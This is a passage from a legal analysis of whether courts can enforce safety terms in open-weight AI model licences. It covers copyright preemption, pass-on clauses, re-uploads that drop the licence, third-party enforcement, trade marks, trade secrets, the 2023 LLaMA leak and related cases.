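Federal judges in New York have been stricter about claims that don't rest on a contract. In *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*, a judge confirmed in December 2025 that copyright law preempts claims of unjust enrichment over model training, as Sookman (2025) reports. In 2026, a court dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition against SerpApi, which sells a scraping tool, and Perplexity, an AI search company that allegedly used the tool to take Reddit posts from Google's results. The claims were essentially complaints about copying, the court found, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). The court did not accept that getting round Google's barriers against bots was an extra element for those claims, although Thompson had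 accepted a similar argument about Reddit's own barriers. Reddit made no contract claim in the New York case, so the ruling doesn't settle how that court would treat one.

### X Corp. v. Bright Data and conflict preemption

A contract that survives section 301 can still fail because it conflicts with the aims of the Copyright Act. Bright Data, which scrapes websites and sells the data, collected public posts from X, whose terms banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose". In May 2024, Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California had no doubt that the terms bound Bright Data, which had known about them throughout. But he held that copyright law preempted X's claims over the copying and sale of the data, including its claim for breach of contract.

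Alsup found that X's terms conflicted with the Copyright Act in three ways, and wrote that X was trying to "entrench its own private copyright system". First, the terms would have let X stop others copying users' posts, although users own their posts and give X only a non-exclusive licence, which doesn't include that right. Second, they would have abolished fair use, the rule that allows some copying of protected works without permission. Third, they would have given X control over material that Congress left free for everyone, such as user names and likes.

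A claim can sometimes survive a conflict with copyright policy. Alsup drew on *In re Jackson* (2020), in which the Second Circuit rejected a rapper's claim over another rapper's use of his voice and name. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, that court's test asks whether the claim conflicts with federal copyright policy and whether it asserts a substantial state interest distinct from those copyright serves. Alsup gave protecting users' privacy as an example of such an interest. But X was asserting its interest in selling the data, and he concluded that it was happy to let others copy posts "so long as it gets paid".

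X then amended its complaint to allege that scrapers used fake accounts and forced it to spend over $100 million a year on extra server capacity. In November 2024, Alsup let the claims about access to X's systems proceed but again rejected the claims about copying. X had also said that it took care not to sell data to bad actors, whereas Bright Data seemed willing to sell to anyone. Alsup accepted that this might justify a claim aimed at the harm from such sales, but X's suit sought no relief from that harm. A developer that sues over a safety term should likewise expect the court to ask what it wants stopped.

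*Bright Data* doesn't bind other judges, and its approach is unusual. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For*, a guest post on Eric Goldman's blog that welcomes the decision, counts it among very few that apply conflict preemption to website terms. The post notes that this approach avoids the many Ninth Circuit cases that reject express preemption of contract claims. A downloader sued in California would therefore have good reason to raise conflict preemption.

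### The four safety terms under both tests

Suppose the Californian developer sues a first downloader who broke all four of its terms. Under section 301, the outcome for each term depends on how closely it resembles one of copyright's exclusive rights.

The weapons term should survive preemption. It has little to do with copying, which made it the weakest of the four terms under *MDY v. Blizzard* but helps the developer here, because even a court that agrees with *ML Genius* should find that a claim for breaching it differs in kind from a copyright claim.

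The safeguards term is less secure. A promise not to remove a model's refusals is largely a promise not to adapt the model. A court that follows *ProCD* would probably enforce it, but one that follows *ML Genius* might not. The watermark term has the same problem if training has built the watermark into the weights. In both cases, the developer could reduce the risk by requiring conduct that falls outside copyright's exclusive rights instead of banning changes. For example, it could require anyone who offers the model to the public to run a filter and label the output as AI-generated.

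The pass-on term regulates distribution, so it is the most exposed under *ML Genius*. The developer can reply that the term also requires the downloader to act, by imposing the terms on the next recipient. A similar argument has had some success with open-source software. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit organisation, sued the television maker Vizio for breach of the GNU General Public License, asking only for an order to release source code. Vizio tried and failed to move the case to federal court on the basis of copyright preemption (Meeker, 2024, *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues*). Meeker also thought that Alsup's emphasis on conflict preemption might give grounds for an appeal.

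The terms rank similarly under conflict preemption, but for different reasons. The weapons term leaves everyone free to copy, study, alter and share the model, and it serves the state's interest in preventing violence, which is unrelated to copyright. The safeguards and watermark terms also serve public interests, but they restrict more of what people could otherwise do with material that nobody owns. The pass-on term restricts sharing itself, so the developer would need to show that the other terms can't be effective without it.

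A ban on training competing models is much more vulnerable. Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, forbade people to use the model or its output to improve any other large language model. Such a ban might survive section 301 in the Ninth Circuit, since the licence in *Altera* also helped a company against a competitor. But it closely resembles the terms in *Bright Data*. Its main purpose is to protect the developer's market, and copyright law already determines how far creators are protected from competition. The developer would also struggle to show that the ban serves a state interest rather than just its own revenue.

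The weapons term could lose this advantage if the developer sold exemptions from it, or sued for a licence fee instead of an order to stop the weapons work. A judge could then say of the developer what Alsup said of X. The developer should also keep any claim about competing models out of a suit over the weapons term.

### The objection that every such term is a private copyright

Critics can object that even the weapons term creates a private copyright. The developer offers everyone a file that nobody owns, then uses a standard form to control what people do with it. Alsup distinguished X's mass-market terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies, and the terms of a gated download are mass-market terms too. He also cited a 1999 article by Lemley on how standard-form contracts conflict with copyright.

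The objection is also practical. If a good purpose is enough to keep a term enforceable, developers will describe commercial restrictions as safety measures. A company could defend a ban on training competing models by claiming that its competitors would build unsafe ones. Courts would then have to judge whether such claims were sincere and well founded, which they are not well placed to do.

In *ProCD*, Easterbrook reasoned that copyright law did not override the licence because contracts do not bind strangers. That reasoning works for a promise by one downloader, but less well for the pass-on term, which the developer includes so that the licence binds everyone who receives the model. The more recipients the term binds, the more the contract resembles a right against the world, as copyright is.

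The objection seems weak against the weapons term, however. Copyright law has never given anyone the freedom to use a work for an attack, even when the work is out of copyright. A state could ban such attacks for everybody without conflicting with the Copyright Act, so it could presumably also enforce a promise not to carry them out. In *Aronson v. Quick Point Pencil* (1979), the Supreme Court enforced a comparable contract, an agreement to pay royalties on a keyholder that never received a patent, partly because the agreement took no idea out of the public domain. The parties had negotiated that agreement, though, and a court might be less willing to enforce a form that millions of people accept.

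### Why AI companies may not want to win this argument

Developers that train on scraped data have a reason to avoid suing over their own terms. When websites sue them, they argue that copyright law overrides the websites' terms and related state-law claims. Anthropic has argued this against Reddit, and Perplexity (2026) made the same argument about Reddit's state-law claims in New York. Google won *ML Genius* with this argument, and it has released Gemma models under licences that restrict their use. If Google sued a Gemma user for breach of contract, the user would presumably cite *ML Genius* in defence.

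Winning such a suit could also help the developer's opponents in other cases, because a ruling that a mass-market licence can restrict the use of uncopyrightable weights would support website owners who want to restrict the use of their data. Vivek Jayaram, an intellectual property lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court*, said that state law gives Reddit "more levers" to protect its data than copyright does. If the developer lost, it would have a published ruling that its safety terms are unenforceable, whereas the current uncertainty may deter some people from breaking them.

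No developer appears to have given this conflict of interest as its reason for not suing, and the cost of litigation may matter more. The conflict also depends on which term the developer wants to enforce. A developer could consistently argue that copyright law overrides Reddit's terms because they restrict copying, but not its own weapons term, which restricts attacks. It would be much harder to defend a ban on training competing models while claiming the right to train on everyone else's websites. AI companies' interests also differ. X, which belongs to the same group as the AI developer xAI, argued in *Bright Data* that its terms were enforceable.

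### Contracts over unprotected data in the EU

EU law reaches almost the opposite result for databases. In *Ryanair v. PR Aviation* (2015), PR Aviation, which ran a Dutch price-comparison site, had taken flight data from Ryanair's website after ticking a box to accept terms that banned automated extraction for commercial purposes. The EU's Database Directive limits what the maker of a protected database can demand by contract. For example, any term that bars a lawful user from extracting insubstantial parts is void. PR Aviation argued that these limits also protected users of Ryanair's data, although the Dutch courts had found that neither copyright nor the database right covered the data.

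The Court of Justice disagreed. It held that the Directive's limits don't apply to a database that the Directive doesn't protect, so the owner may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law. Oddly, an owner with no database right can therefore impose stricter terms than an owner who has one.

A European licence would therefore be no weaker if the weights failed to qualify for the database right, and the developer might even have more freedom in writing it. National rules on unfair standard terms, such as Germany's, would still apply. To benefit from *Ryanair*, a developer could choose the law of an EU country for its European downloaders. If the developer chose Californian law instead, a downloader sued in Europe could argue that US preemption applied as part of that law. *Ryanair* helps only against someone who accepted the terms, as PR Aviation did when it ticked the box.

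## Making the terms follow copies and modified models

Under the rule of privity, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. This causes little trouble for most online services, because nobody can use them without opening an account and accepting the terms. But as Henderson and Lemley point out, open-weight licences are meant to let people share the model, so many users never visit the developer's page. Even with a clear clickwrap agreement and good records, the developer has a promise only from the first downloader, not from anyone who gets the file later.

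### How a re-upload loses the terms

Suppose a first downloader of the Californian developer's model runs a small tax business. She accepts the four safety terms, downloads the weights and fine-tunes them on a few thousand tax documents, which produces a new file with slightly different numbers. She then creates a page for the tax model on a hosting site and enters Apache 2.0 in the licence field, perhaps because she uses it for all her code.

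A stranger finds her page, which has a permissive licence and no access gate, and downloads the model. He compresses it to run on a laptop and uploads the result with the same licence label. People who download his version may not know that the Californian developer exists.

The developer can sue the business owner for breaking the pass-on term. But the stranger made no promises to the developer, so he can strip out any remaining refusals or use the model to plan a cyberattack without breaking a contract with the developer.

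Popular models go through many rounds of copying and modification. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family trees of models on Hugging Face, using a collection of 1.86 million. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives spread over several generations. Only 18 were made directly from IBM's model, and the other 128 were made from somebody else's version of it. IBM had released Granite under a permissive licence with no safety terms. If it had attached any, they would have reached most of the derivatives only through an intermediary.

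### Why share-alike software licences survive a wrong label

A share-alike licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), requires anyone who distributes a modified version of a program to use the same licence. If someone re-uploads GPL code with an MIT label, the original terms still apply, even though later users never agreed to them. Under version 2 of the GPL, nobody has to accept the licence, but nothing else gives them permission to modify or distribute the program. Each recipient gets a licence directly from the original author, even if they got the code from someone else.

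A stranger who relies on the false MIT label therefore has no permission from anyone entitled to give it. If he distributes the code on MIT terms, he infringes copyright, even if he made an honest mistake, and he must either comply with the GPL or stop distributing the code.

A developer could copy this wording into a licence for weights, but it works only if the person who receives a copy needs permission to use it. If copyright doesn't protect the weights, that person can refuse the licence and still use them.

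Showing that the stranger later read the terms doesn't help much either. In US law, a contract normally requires each side to give something. In *Register.com v. Verio*, Verio got fresh data from Register.com every day. But the stranger took his file from the tax business, and the developer has given him nothing in return for a promise. The developer could offer security fixes to anyone who registers and accepts the terms. Some businesses would sign up, but someone planning a cyberattack probably wouldn't.

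### How often licences change on the way

The largest study of this problem, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), traced models into the applications that use them. The researchers collected information on 1,627,519 models up to April 2025 and selected the 9,112 with more than 20 likes. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for Python programs that named these models. To exclude programs that mentioned a model only in a comment, they checked the code for commands that run one. This left 136,375 projects using 6,999 models. They then compared the licences of the models and projects against a table of compatible licences, extended with rules for AI-specific licences.

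Of 362,424 links between models and projects, 128,568 (35.5 percent) had conflicting licences. In about 85 percent of the conflicts, a project under a permissive licence used a model under an AI-specific one. Projects kept the AI-specific type of licence in only 0.4 percent of cases.

The 0.4 percent figure overstates the loss. Programmers can put their own code under the MIT licence while the model it uses stays under Meta's. Many of these programs probably don't contain the weights, but fetch them from the model's page when someone runs the program. If that page has a gate, the user still has to accept the terms there. Jewitt and colleagues count a conflict anyway, because they interpret AI licences as requiring an application to include the model's terms whatever licence covers its code. When they used the European Union's compatibility rules, which don't account for AI-specific terms,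 the conflict rate was 3.2 percent. The study is better evidence that people who read an application's licence will rarely learn about the safety terms on the model it uses.

Laufer and colleagues compared models with the models they came from, which is closer to the case of the tax business. They found that licences tended to shift from restrictive terms to permissive or share-alike ones. For example, models under the Llama 3 licence tended to be upstream of models under Apache 2.0. They note that these changes sometimes depart from the original model's terms, and suggest that developers' preference for open source outweighs the pressure to comply. Because uploaders choose the labels used in the study, the data don't capture cases where people hide where a model came from. An uploader who chose the wrong label may also have included the original licence in a separate file.

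Much of the loss seems to come from carelessness. Jewitt and colleagues' software found a compatible licence for the application in 86.4 percent of the conflicts, so most of these programmers could have complied by choosing a different licence. Better labelling would help with people like the owner of the tax business, but not with anyone who removes the terms on purpose.

### Clauses that oblige re-uploaders to pass the terms on

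Licences usually cover copies and modified models through a pass-on clause, which requires anyone who shares them to keep the original use restrictions. Every RAIL licence has one. Under an "Open" RAIL licence, people who re-upload the model can otherwise choose their own terms, including commercial ones, according to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*. The licence for the BigCode research project's code-writing models also requires people who share a modified version to supply documentation at least as good as the original's, according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023).

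These clauses have been poorly drafted. OpenRAIL-M, the model licence from the BigScience research project, requires re-uploaders to include the use restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in any agreement covering the model. In *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, the lawyer Kyle Mitchell asks who is supposed to be able to enforce that provision. Re-uploaders have to make the restrictions enforceable, but the clause doesn't require them to enforce the restrictions. Under another sentence, they must require their users "to comply" with the restrictions. Mitchell would add "agree to", because agreement is what creates a contract.

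Mitchell describes a stronger licence that would require re-uploaders to bind their users to the terms, act against those who break them, and report suspected violations to the original developer. People harmed by misuse could enforce the restrictions themselves. The Californian developer could also require each re-uploader to use a clickwrap and keep records of acceptance, since a pass-on clause is of little use if the next recipient gets only a browsewrap.

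Demanding clauses like these would put off some honest users, and they would still work only if every re-uploader kept the terms. If nine in ten re-uploaders did so, the terms would survive five re-uploads about 59 percent of the time. Once one person drops the terms, everyone who gets the model through that person is free of them, even if later re-uploaders are careful.

A developer could instead try to have every user download the weights directly from it and accept its terms. In 2023, the makers of Vicuna, a chatbot built on Meta's first Llama model, published only the differences between their weights and Meta's. Users had to obtain the original weights separately and combine the two. Many people now share adapters, small files of extra weights that work only alongside the original model. A licence could allow people to share adapters and differences but not complete models, so that everyone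 who followed the rules would get the original weights from the developer.

This arrangement lasts only until someone uploads a complete copy. A ban on sharing complete copies is also closer to copyright's distribution right than an ordinary pass-on term is, so a court that followed *ML Genius* would be more likely to find the ban preempted.

### Third-party beneficiaries and the Vizio case

Suppose the tax business does pass the terms on and the stranger accepts them. His contract is with the business, which may not care what he does with the model, so the developer needs a way to enforce a contract it isn't a party to.

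Many legal systems let a third-party beneficiary, an outsider whom the parties meant to benefit, enforce a contract. Under the California Supreme Court's test in *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the outsider must show that it would benefit from the contract, that providing this benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and that letting it sue is consistent with the contract's aims and the parties' reasonable expectations. In England, a 1999 statute lets an outsider enforce a term if the contract expressly allows it.

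Mitchell applies the idea to OpenRAIL-M with an example in which BigScience releases a model, another company improves it, and someone uses the improved version to harass a person online. He finds the licence unclear on whether the victim or BigScience could sue the harasser. A new licence could avoid this uncertainty by requiring anyone who re-uploads the model to name the original developer, and perhaps the victims of misuse, in their own agreement as people who may enforce the safety terms.

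The leading American test of whether people who receive software can enforce its open licence is the Software Freedom Conservancy's suit against Vizio. The Conservancy bought a Vizio television in 2018 and asked for the source code of the GPL software on it. Dissatisfied with Vizio's answers, it sued in a California state court in 2021. According to DLA Piper (2026), copyright holders had brought all the previous US cases over the version of the GPL at issue. The Conservancy sued as a customer, arguing that the GPL is a contract meant to benefit people who receive the software.

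The case has moved slowly. In December 2023 the court held that copyright law did not preempt the contract claim and refused to end the case without a trial, according to DLA Piper's *SFC v. Vizio survives motion for summary judgment on third-party beneficiary issue* (2024). In early December 2025 Judge Leal issued a tentative ruling that Vizio owed the Conservancy the source code. Later that month she ruled for Vizio on a narrower question, holding that the licence did not require it to supply code that owners could reinstall on their televisions. The court then cancelled the January trial because of another case, according to FOSS Force's *Docket Traffic Jam Delays Software Freedom Conservancy vs Vizio Trial* (2026).

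In February 2026 the judge left the main question, whether customers can enforce the GPL, for trial. Baker Botts' *When Consumers Enforce Open Source* explains that she considered it unsettled partly because the evidence about the licence's purpose and scope conflicted. The Software Freedom Conservancy also argues that Vizio directly promised it the source code, because a menu on the television offered the code and an employee accepted the offer through customer support. The parties dispute when this happened and who made the request, so that argument also needs a trial. The Conservancy lists the trial for late 2026, and no verdict appears to have come by early December.

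A victory for the Conservancy would be of limited help to a model developer. The parties dispute what the GPL was meant to do because it doesn't plainly state whether recipients can sue, and a developer writing a licence today can state this. A victory also wouldn't make anyone liable who isn't already bound by a contract. Vizio needed permission to copy the GPL software, so the Conservancy can argue that Vizio accepted the licence. The stranger who downloaded a model labelled Apache 2.0 made no agreement about safety terms, so a beneficiary has none to enforce against him.

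Like a developer that gives its model away, the Conservancy may struggle to prove a financial loss, as Baker Botts notes. The court could still order Vizio to hand over the code.

### Persuading someone else to break the terms

Someone who is not a party to a contract can be liable for inducing a party to break it. In *Lumley v Gye* (1853), an English court allowed a theatre manager to sue a rival who had lured away his opera singer. In California, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant knew of a valid contract and deliberately acted to cause its breach or disruption, and that the breach or disruption occurred and caused a loss.

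The Californian developer could use this claim against someone who pays a first downloader to supply a copy without the safeguards. The chipmaker in *Altera v. Clear Logic* won on such a claim, and the Ninth Circuit held that copyright law did not preempt it. The court reached the same conclusion on preemption in *MDY v. Blizzard* but left the merits for trial. The Second Circuit has been stricter. In *Harper & Row v. Nation* (1983), it held that copyright law preempted a claim that a magazine had interfered with a publishing contract by printing extracts from an unpublished book. As with a contract claim, the developer is therefore safer relying on the weapons term than on the pass-on term.

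None of this applies to the stranger who found the tax model. He didn't know about the original licence, and the business had already broken it by then. The developer could write to tell him about the licence, but running a file he already has doesn't cause anybody to break a promise. The letter would matter more if he later asked the business for a new version without the terms.

Henderson and Lemley also consider a claim against a first downloader who works with a third party to avoid the contract. They warn that winning the claim may achieve little if the downloader is an individual or a small business and the third party remains free to use what it received.

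### Restrictions that travel with an object

Some promises about land bind later owners who never made them. In *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848), an English court stopped a man from building on the garden in London's Leicester Square because he had known when he bought it that an earlier owner had promised to keep it open. A developer would like the same rule for weights, so that the safety terms would bind anyone who took the file knowing about them.

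Courts are much less willing to enforce such restrictions on movable goods. Lexmark sold printer cartridges at a discount to customers who promised to use them once and return them only to Lexmark. Other companies acquired the empty cartridges, refilled them and resold them. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that Lexmark could not use its patents against these companies, because selling the cartridges had exhausted its patent rights. It could still sue customers who broke their promises. A model developer probably does not even own a right in its weights comparable to Lexmark's patents.

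Courts have sometimes let restrictions on software bind people who later acquire it. Henderson and Lemley observe that the terms in these cases were generally attached to a specific item and shown again to each new user. Developers can't easily show terms to each new user of model weights, because the file doesn't display anything and users can switch to inference software that doesn't show the terms. Copying weights also creates a new file rather than transferring the original, so it's unclear what object the restriction would attach to.

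The developer can put the licence inside the model file if the file format has a field for it, as some do. The licence would then be less likely to be lost by accident when people rename or compress the model. Including it would also help prove that someone knew about the terms, which matters in a claim for inducing breach of contract. But knowing about the terms does not amount to agreeing to them, and anyone can delete the field.

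### Trade marks control the name

Trade mark law applies even to people who never agreed to the developer's terms. A developer that owns the name of its model can sue anyone who uses that name in a way likely to confuse people about who made or approved a product. It could therefore let re-uploaders use the name only if they kept the safeguards and the watermark. Google does something similar with Android. Anyone can modify the published code, but a manufacturer that wants to sell phones under the Android name has to meet Google's compatibility requirements.

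People who don't want to meet such requirements can choose another name. In 2006, Mozilla objected when the developers of Debian, a free operating system, distributed a modified version of the Firefox browser under its original name. They renamed it Iceweasel and went on distributing it for about ten years. Someone who removes a model's refusals and publishes the result could also rename it, and could generally still state truthfully which model it came from.

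The developer probably couldn't use trade mark law to make someone who copies the model acknowledge its source. In *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003), a company copied a television series whose copyright had expired and sold it as its own. The Supreme Court held that leaving out the original producer did not misstate the origin of the goods.

Meta's recent Llama licences require people who distribute a model built with Llama to put "Llama" at the start of its name. This makes derivatives easier to find, but it also exposes Meta to the risk of losing its trademark. In the United States, the owner of a trademark can lose it by letting others use it without controlling the quality of their products, as the organisation behind the Freecycle name did in a 2010 Ninth Circuit case. If Meta ignored models that carried the Llama name but had no safeguards, it would weaken its claim to the name.

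### Llama and China's military

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted Llama for military use. In a paper that June, six researchers, some from institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's leading research body, described a tool called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters to answer questions on military subjects, and intended it to help with intelligence work and operational decisions. The training data included only about 100,000 records of military dialogue, and Reuters could not confirm what the tool could do.

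Meta replied that any use of its models by the People's Liberation Army was unauthorised and violated its acceptable-use policy, which banned military uses. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little when China was investing heavily in its own AI. Meta does not appear to have sued anyone.

Meta would first have had to show how the researchers got the weights. If they had accepted the licence to download the weights from Meta, they had broken that agreement. If they had used one of the many copies in circulation, they may never have agreed to the licence, and Meta would have needed to find whoever supplied the copy. Trade mark law would not have helped, because the name ChatBIT did not use Meta's trade marks. Even with a signed contract, Meta could hardly have expected a Chinese military institute to obey an American judgment.

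A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US government agencies and their contractors could use Llama for national security work. If Meta had sued over its ban on military use, the defendants could have cited this decision to argue that Meta objected more to particular armies using its model than to military use in general. Meta would then have had to explain what public interest the ban served.

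## Keeping some control through trade secret and unfair competition law

Trade secret law can bind people who never promised the developer anything. Someone who acquires a secret, and knows or ought to know that it leaked, can be liable to its owner. A trade secret also doesn't need a human author, so the main argument against copyright in weights doesn't apply. But the information has to be secret, and an open-weight release makes the weights public, so trade secret law is useful mainly to developers who keep some information secret.

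### What the developer must prove

A developer in the United States can sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 or under state law, which in nearly every state follows a model statute, the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. The tests are much the same. The information must be valuable because other people don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means, and the owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The owner must also prove misappropriation, which means acquiring the secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without consent, either in breach of a duty or knowing that it was improperly obtained.

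Improper means include theft, bribery, deception and breach of a duty of secrecy. A person who did none of these things is still liable if they had reason to know that their supplier did.

Weights that a developer keeps on its own servers should easily qualify as a trade secret, because they are expensive to train and a competitor with the file would avoid that expense. Given the doubts about copyright, trade secret law seems to give the developer its safest claim to weights it guards well.

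### Why publication ends the secret

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that an owner who discloses a secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the property right in it. An open-weight release discloses the weights in this way. Requiring people to accept safety terms before downloading doesn't prevent the loss, because those terms restrict what people do with the model but leave them free to share it, and the pass-on term is there because they are expected to.

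Trade secret law also permits reverse engineering, taking a product apart to learn how it works. In *Kewanee v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court treated it as a fair and honest way to discover a secret, and the 2016 Act expressly excludes it from the definition of improper means. Anyone who lawfully has the weights can therefore study them, work out how the developer trained the refusals, and use what they learn. If the licence bans reverse engineering, the developer may have a contract claim against a person who accepted its terms.

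The rule gives less protection to people who extract information from a service they don't control. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a federal appeals court held that using a bot to take millions of insurance quotes from a public website could be improper, even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer that hosts its model could make a similar argument against someone who reconstructs the model from huge numbers of its answers, but it couldn't make that argument about a file it had given away.

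### What a developer can still hold back

Most open-weight developers publish a model's weights but not everything about how they trained it. They can keep the training code, data mixture, filtering methods and results of failed experiments as trade secrets, provided that the published model doesn't readily reveal them. This protects the developer against competitors and departing employees, but it does little to support the safety terms, since people can run the model, and usually remove its refusals, without that information. Secrecy can still protect particular safeguards. For example, a developer that left dangerous biology texts out of the training data could keep the list of those texts secret so that nobody could use it to restore the missing knowledge.

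The developer could also keep the weights themselves secret and supply them only to a limited group under a confidentiality agreement. Suppose the Californian developer publishes a small model and gives a larger one to selected laboratories, which promise to keep the file secret and obey the weapons term. If a laboratory leaks the file, the developer can sue it for breach of contract, as well as any outsiders who knowingly take the leaked copy.

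This arrangement also strengthens the weapons term. Misappropriation includes using a secret acquired under a duty to "limit the use" of it, so a laboratory that used the larger model for a cyberattack would arguably be misusing a trade secret as well as breaking a promise. An outsider who knew about the duty and took a copy from the laboratory could be liable on the same basis, even without accepting a licence.

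Henderson and Lemley note that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration suggested staged release as a possible policy, in which the developer widens access as it learns about the risks. Trade secret law fits the early stages of such a plan, but once the developer opens the model to everybody, it can't make the weights secret again.

### How large the group can grow

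No statute limits how many people may share a secret. In *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995), a federal court in California considered religious texts that the Church of Scientology had shown to thousands of members. The court saw no reason why the number of readers alone should end trade secret protection, because the members had a duty of confidentiality. A developer could therefore share weights with thousands of researchers who owe the same duty and still have a trade secret.

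The developer would have a much weaker case if anybody could join the group by ticking a box. Competitors could then get the file by asking, and a court might well decide that the confidentiality clause was a formality. A developer that checks applicants' identities, refuses some applicants, restricts copying and investigates leaks has better evidence that it took reasonable measures. It could also make different tiny changes to the weights in each copy, so that it could trace a leaked file to its source.

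The risk of leaks probably limits the number of recipients sooner than the law does, because a single leak can be enough to end the file's secrecy. If each recipient independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the file in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 10 percent with 100 recipients and 63 percent with 1,000.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta released its first LLaMA model to a limited group on 24 February 2023. According to *Runaway LLaMA*, researchers had to apply for access and agree to a non-commercial licence, and Meta decided on applications case by case. About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent, which let people download the weights from one another's computers. Meta did not deny the leak. It defended its release strategy and said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", according to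 Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

Meta may have had a trade secret claim against the leaker, since the weights were valuable and, until then, not public. It is less clear whether Meta had taken reasonable measures to protect them. In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal told Meta that its protections seemed minimal and that it should have known the model would spread. Their letter, which Hawley's office published with *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to prevent a leak. The letter was political criticism, not a legal finding, but a defendant's lawyers would have asked the same questions. They would also have checked whether the licence banned sharing, because agreeing to use a model only for research does not oblige someone to keep it secret.

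Meta relied on copyright instead. On 20 March it asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a project with a script that downloaded the weights from another site. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) described the company as "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights" in the model. Because Meta alleged that most copies of the project also infringed, GitHub applied the notice to a network of 403 repositories. Meta had also sent takedown requests to Hugging Face, which removed copies of the model.

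Copyright was attractive in practice because websites usually remove material after a takedown notice without a court order, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has no such procedure for trade secrets. But a user can contest the notice, and GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* explains that the site then restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. To keep contested copies offline, Meta would have had to argue in court that copyright protected its weights. Meta did not do so, and that July it published Llama 2 for anyone who accepted the licence.

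### Whether people who download a leaked copy are liable

The best guide is a dispute over DVD encryption. Film studios protected their discs with a system called CSS, which the DVD Copy Control Association licensed to equipment makers under confidentiality terms. In October 1999, DeCSS, a program that could decrypt the discs, appeared on the internet. Its author had apparently learned the secret by reverse engineering a licensed DVD player program whose terms prohibited this. Andrew Bunner, who had played no part in that work, posted DeCSS on his website, and the association sued him.

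A California trial court ordered Bunner to stop posting the program but refused to ban links to other sites that carried it, according to Stanford CIS's *Free Speech Challenge to Trade Secret Injunction Rejected in California DeCSS Case* (2003). The Supreme Court of California held in *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) that free speech did not prevent such an order. In reaching that decision, it assumed that CSS was still secret and that Bunner had reason to know it had been improperly obtained, and it sent the case back to a lower court to check the evidence.

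Bunner's lawyers disputed both assumptions. The digital rights group EFF (2003) argued in their brief that CSS could hardly still be secret after numerous people unconnected to Bunner had republished DeCSS around the world. In February 2004 the state Court of Appeal agreed that the association had not shown the information was still secret when Bunner posted it, and overturned the order. According to LexPlug's *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner*, the rule is that widespread internet publication "may destroy" a trade secret. The court left open the possibility that a secret could survive an obscure or brief posting.

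A downloader's liability for leaked weights therefore depends heavily on timing. Someone who torrented LLaMA in the first hours, through a discussion that described it as a leak, had reason to know that the source was improper, and the weights were arguably still secret. A month later, copies were widespread, and the weights were probably no longer secret. The leaker would still be liable for the loss. A developer that wants to stop the spread has to act within days, and may not know whom to sue.

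Bunner's case also casts doubt on whether a licence can expand what counts as improper means. In a separate opinion in 2003, Justice Moreno objected that no court had let a company use a consumer form contract to make reverse engineering improper and then sue people who had never signed it. If he is right, a developer can't use trade secret law to enforce its licence's ban on reverse engineering against second-hand users.

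### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Stealing trade secrets is also a federal crime. The leading AI case concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said that while he was preparing to work for Chinese companies, he took thousands of pages about the chips, hardware and software Google uses to train large models. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the material, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026 the jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

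A conviction for economic espionage requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. After the verdict, the US Department of Justice said Ding had meant to help two entities controlled by the Chinese government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria found the evidence insufficient and threw out the seven espionage counts, but he upheld the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). His ruling, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government.

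Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay almost $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding was appealing his conviction in October, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

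The case confirms that documents about training infrastructure can be trade secrets, which matters to a developer that publishes weights but not methods. It is less useful against somebody who leaks weights on principle, because the theft offence requires an intention to economically benefit someone other than the owner. A person who posts a model on 4chan because they believe it should be free may have no such intention. Prosecutors could consider hacking charges if that person broke into a computer to get the model.

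### How far US law reaches abroad

*Motorola v. Hytera* (2024) gives trade secret owners an advantage over copyright owners. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, hired engineers from Motorola's office in Malaysia, who brought thousands of confidential documents and source code. Hytera used these to develop competing radios, which it sold around the world.

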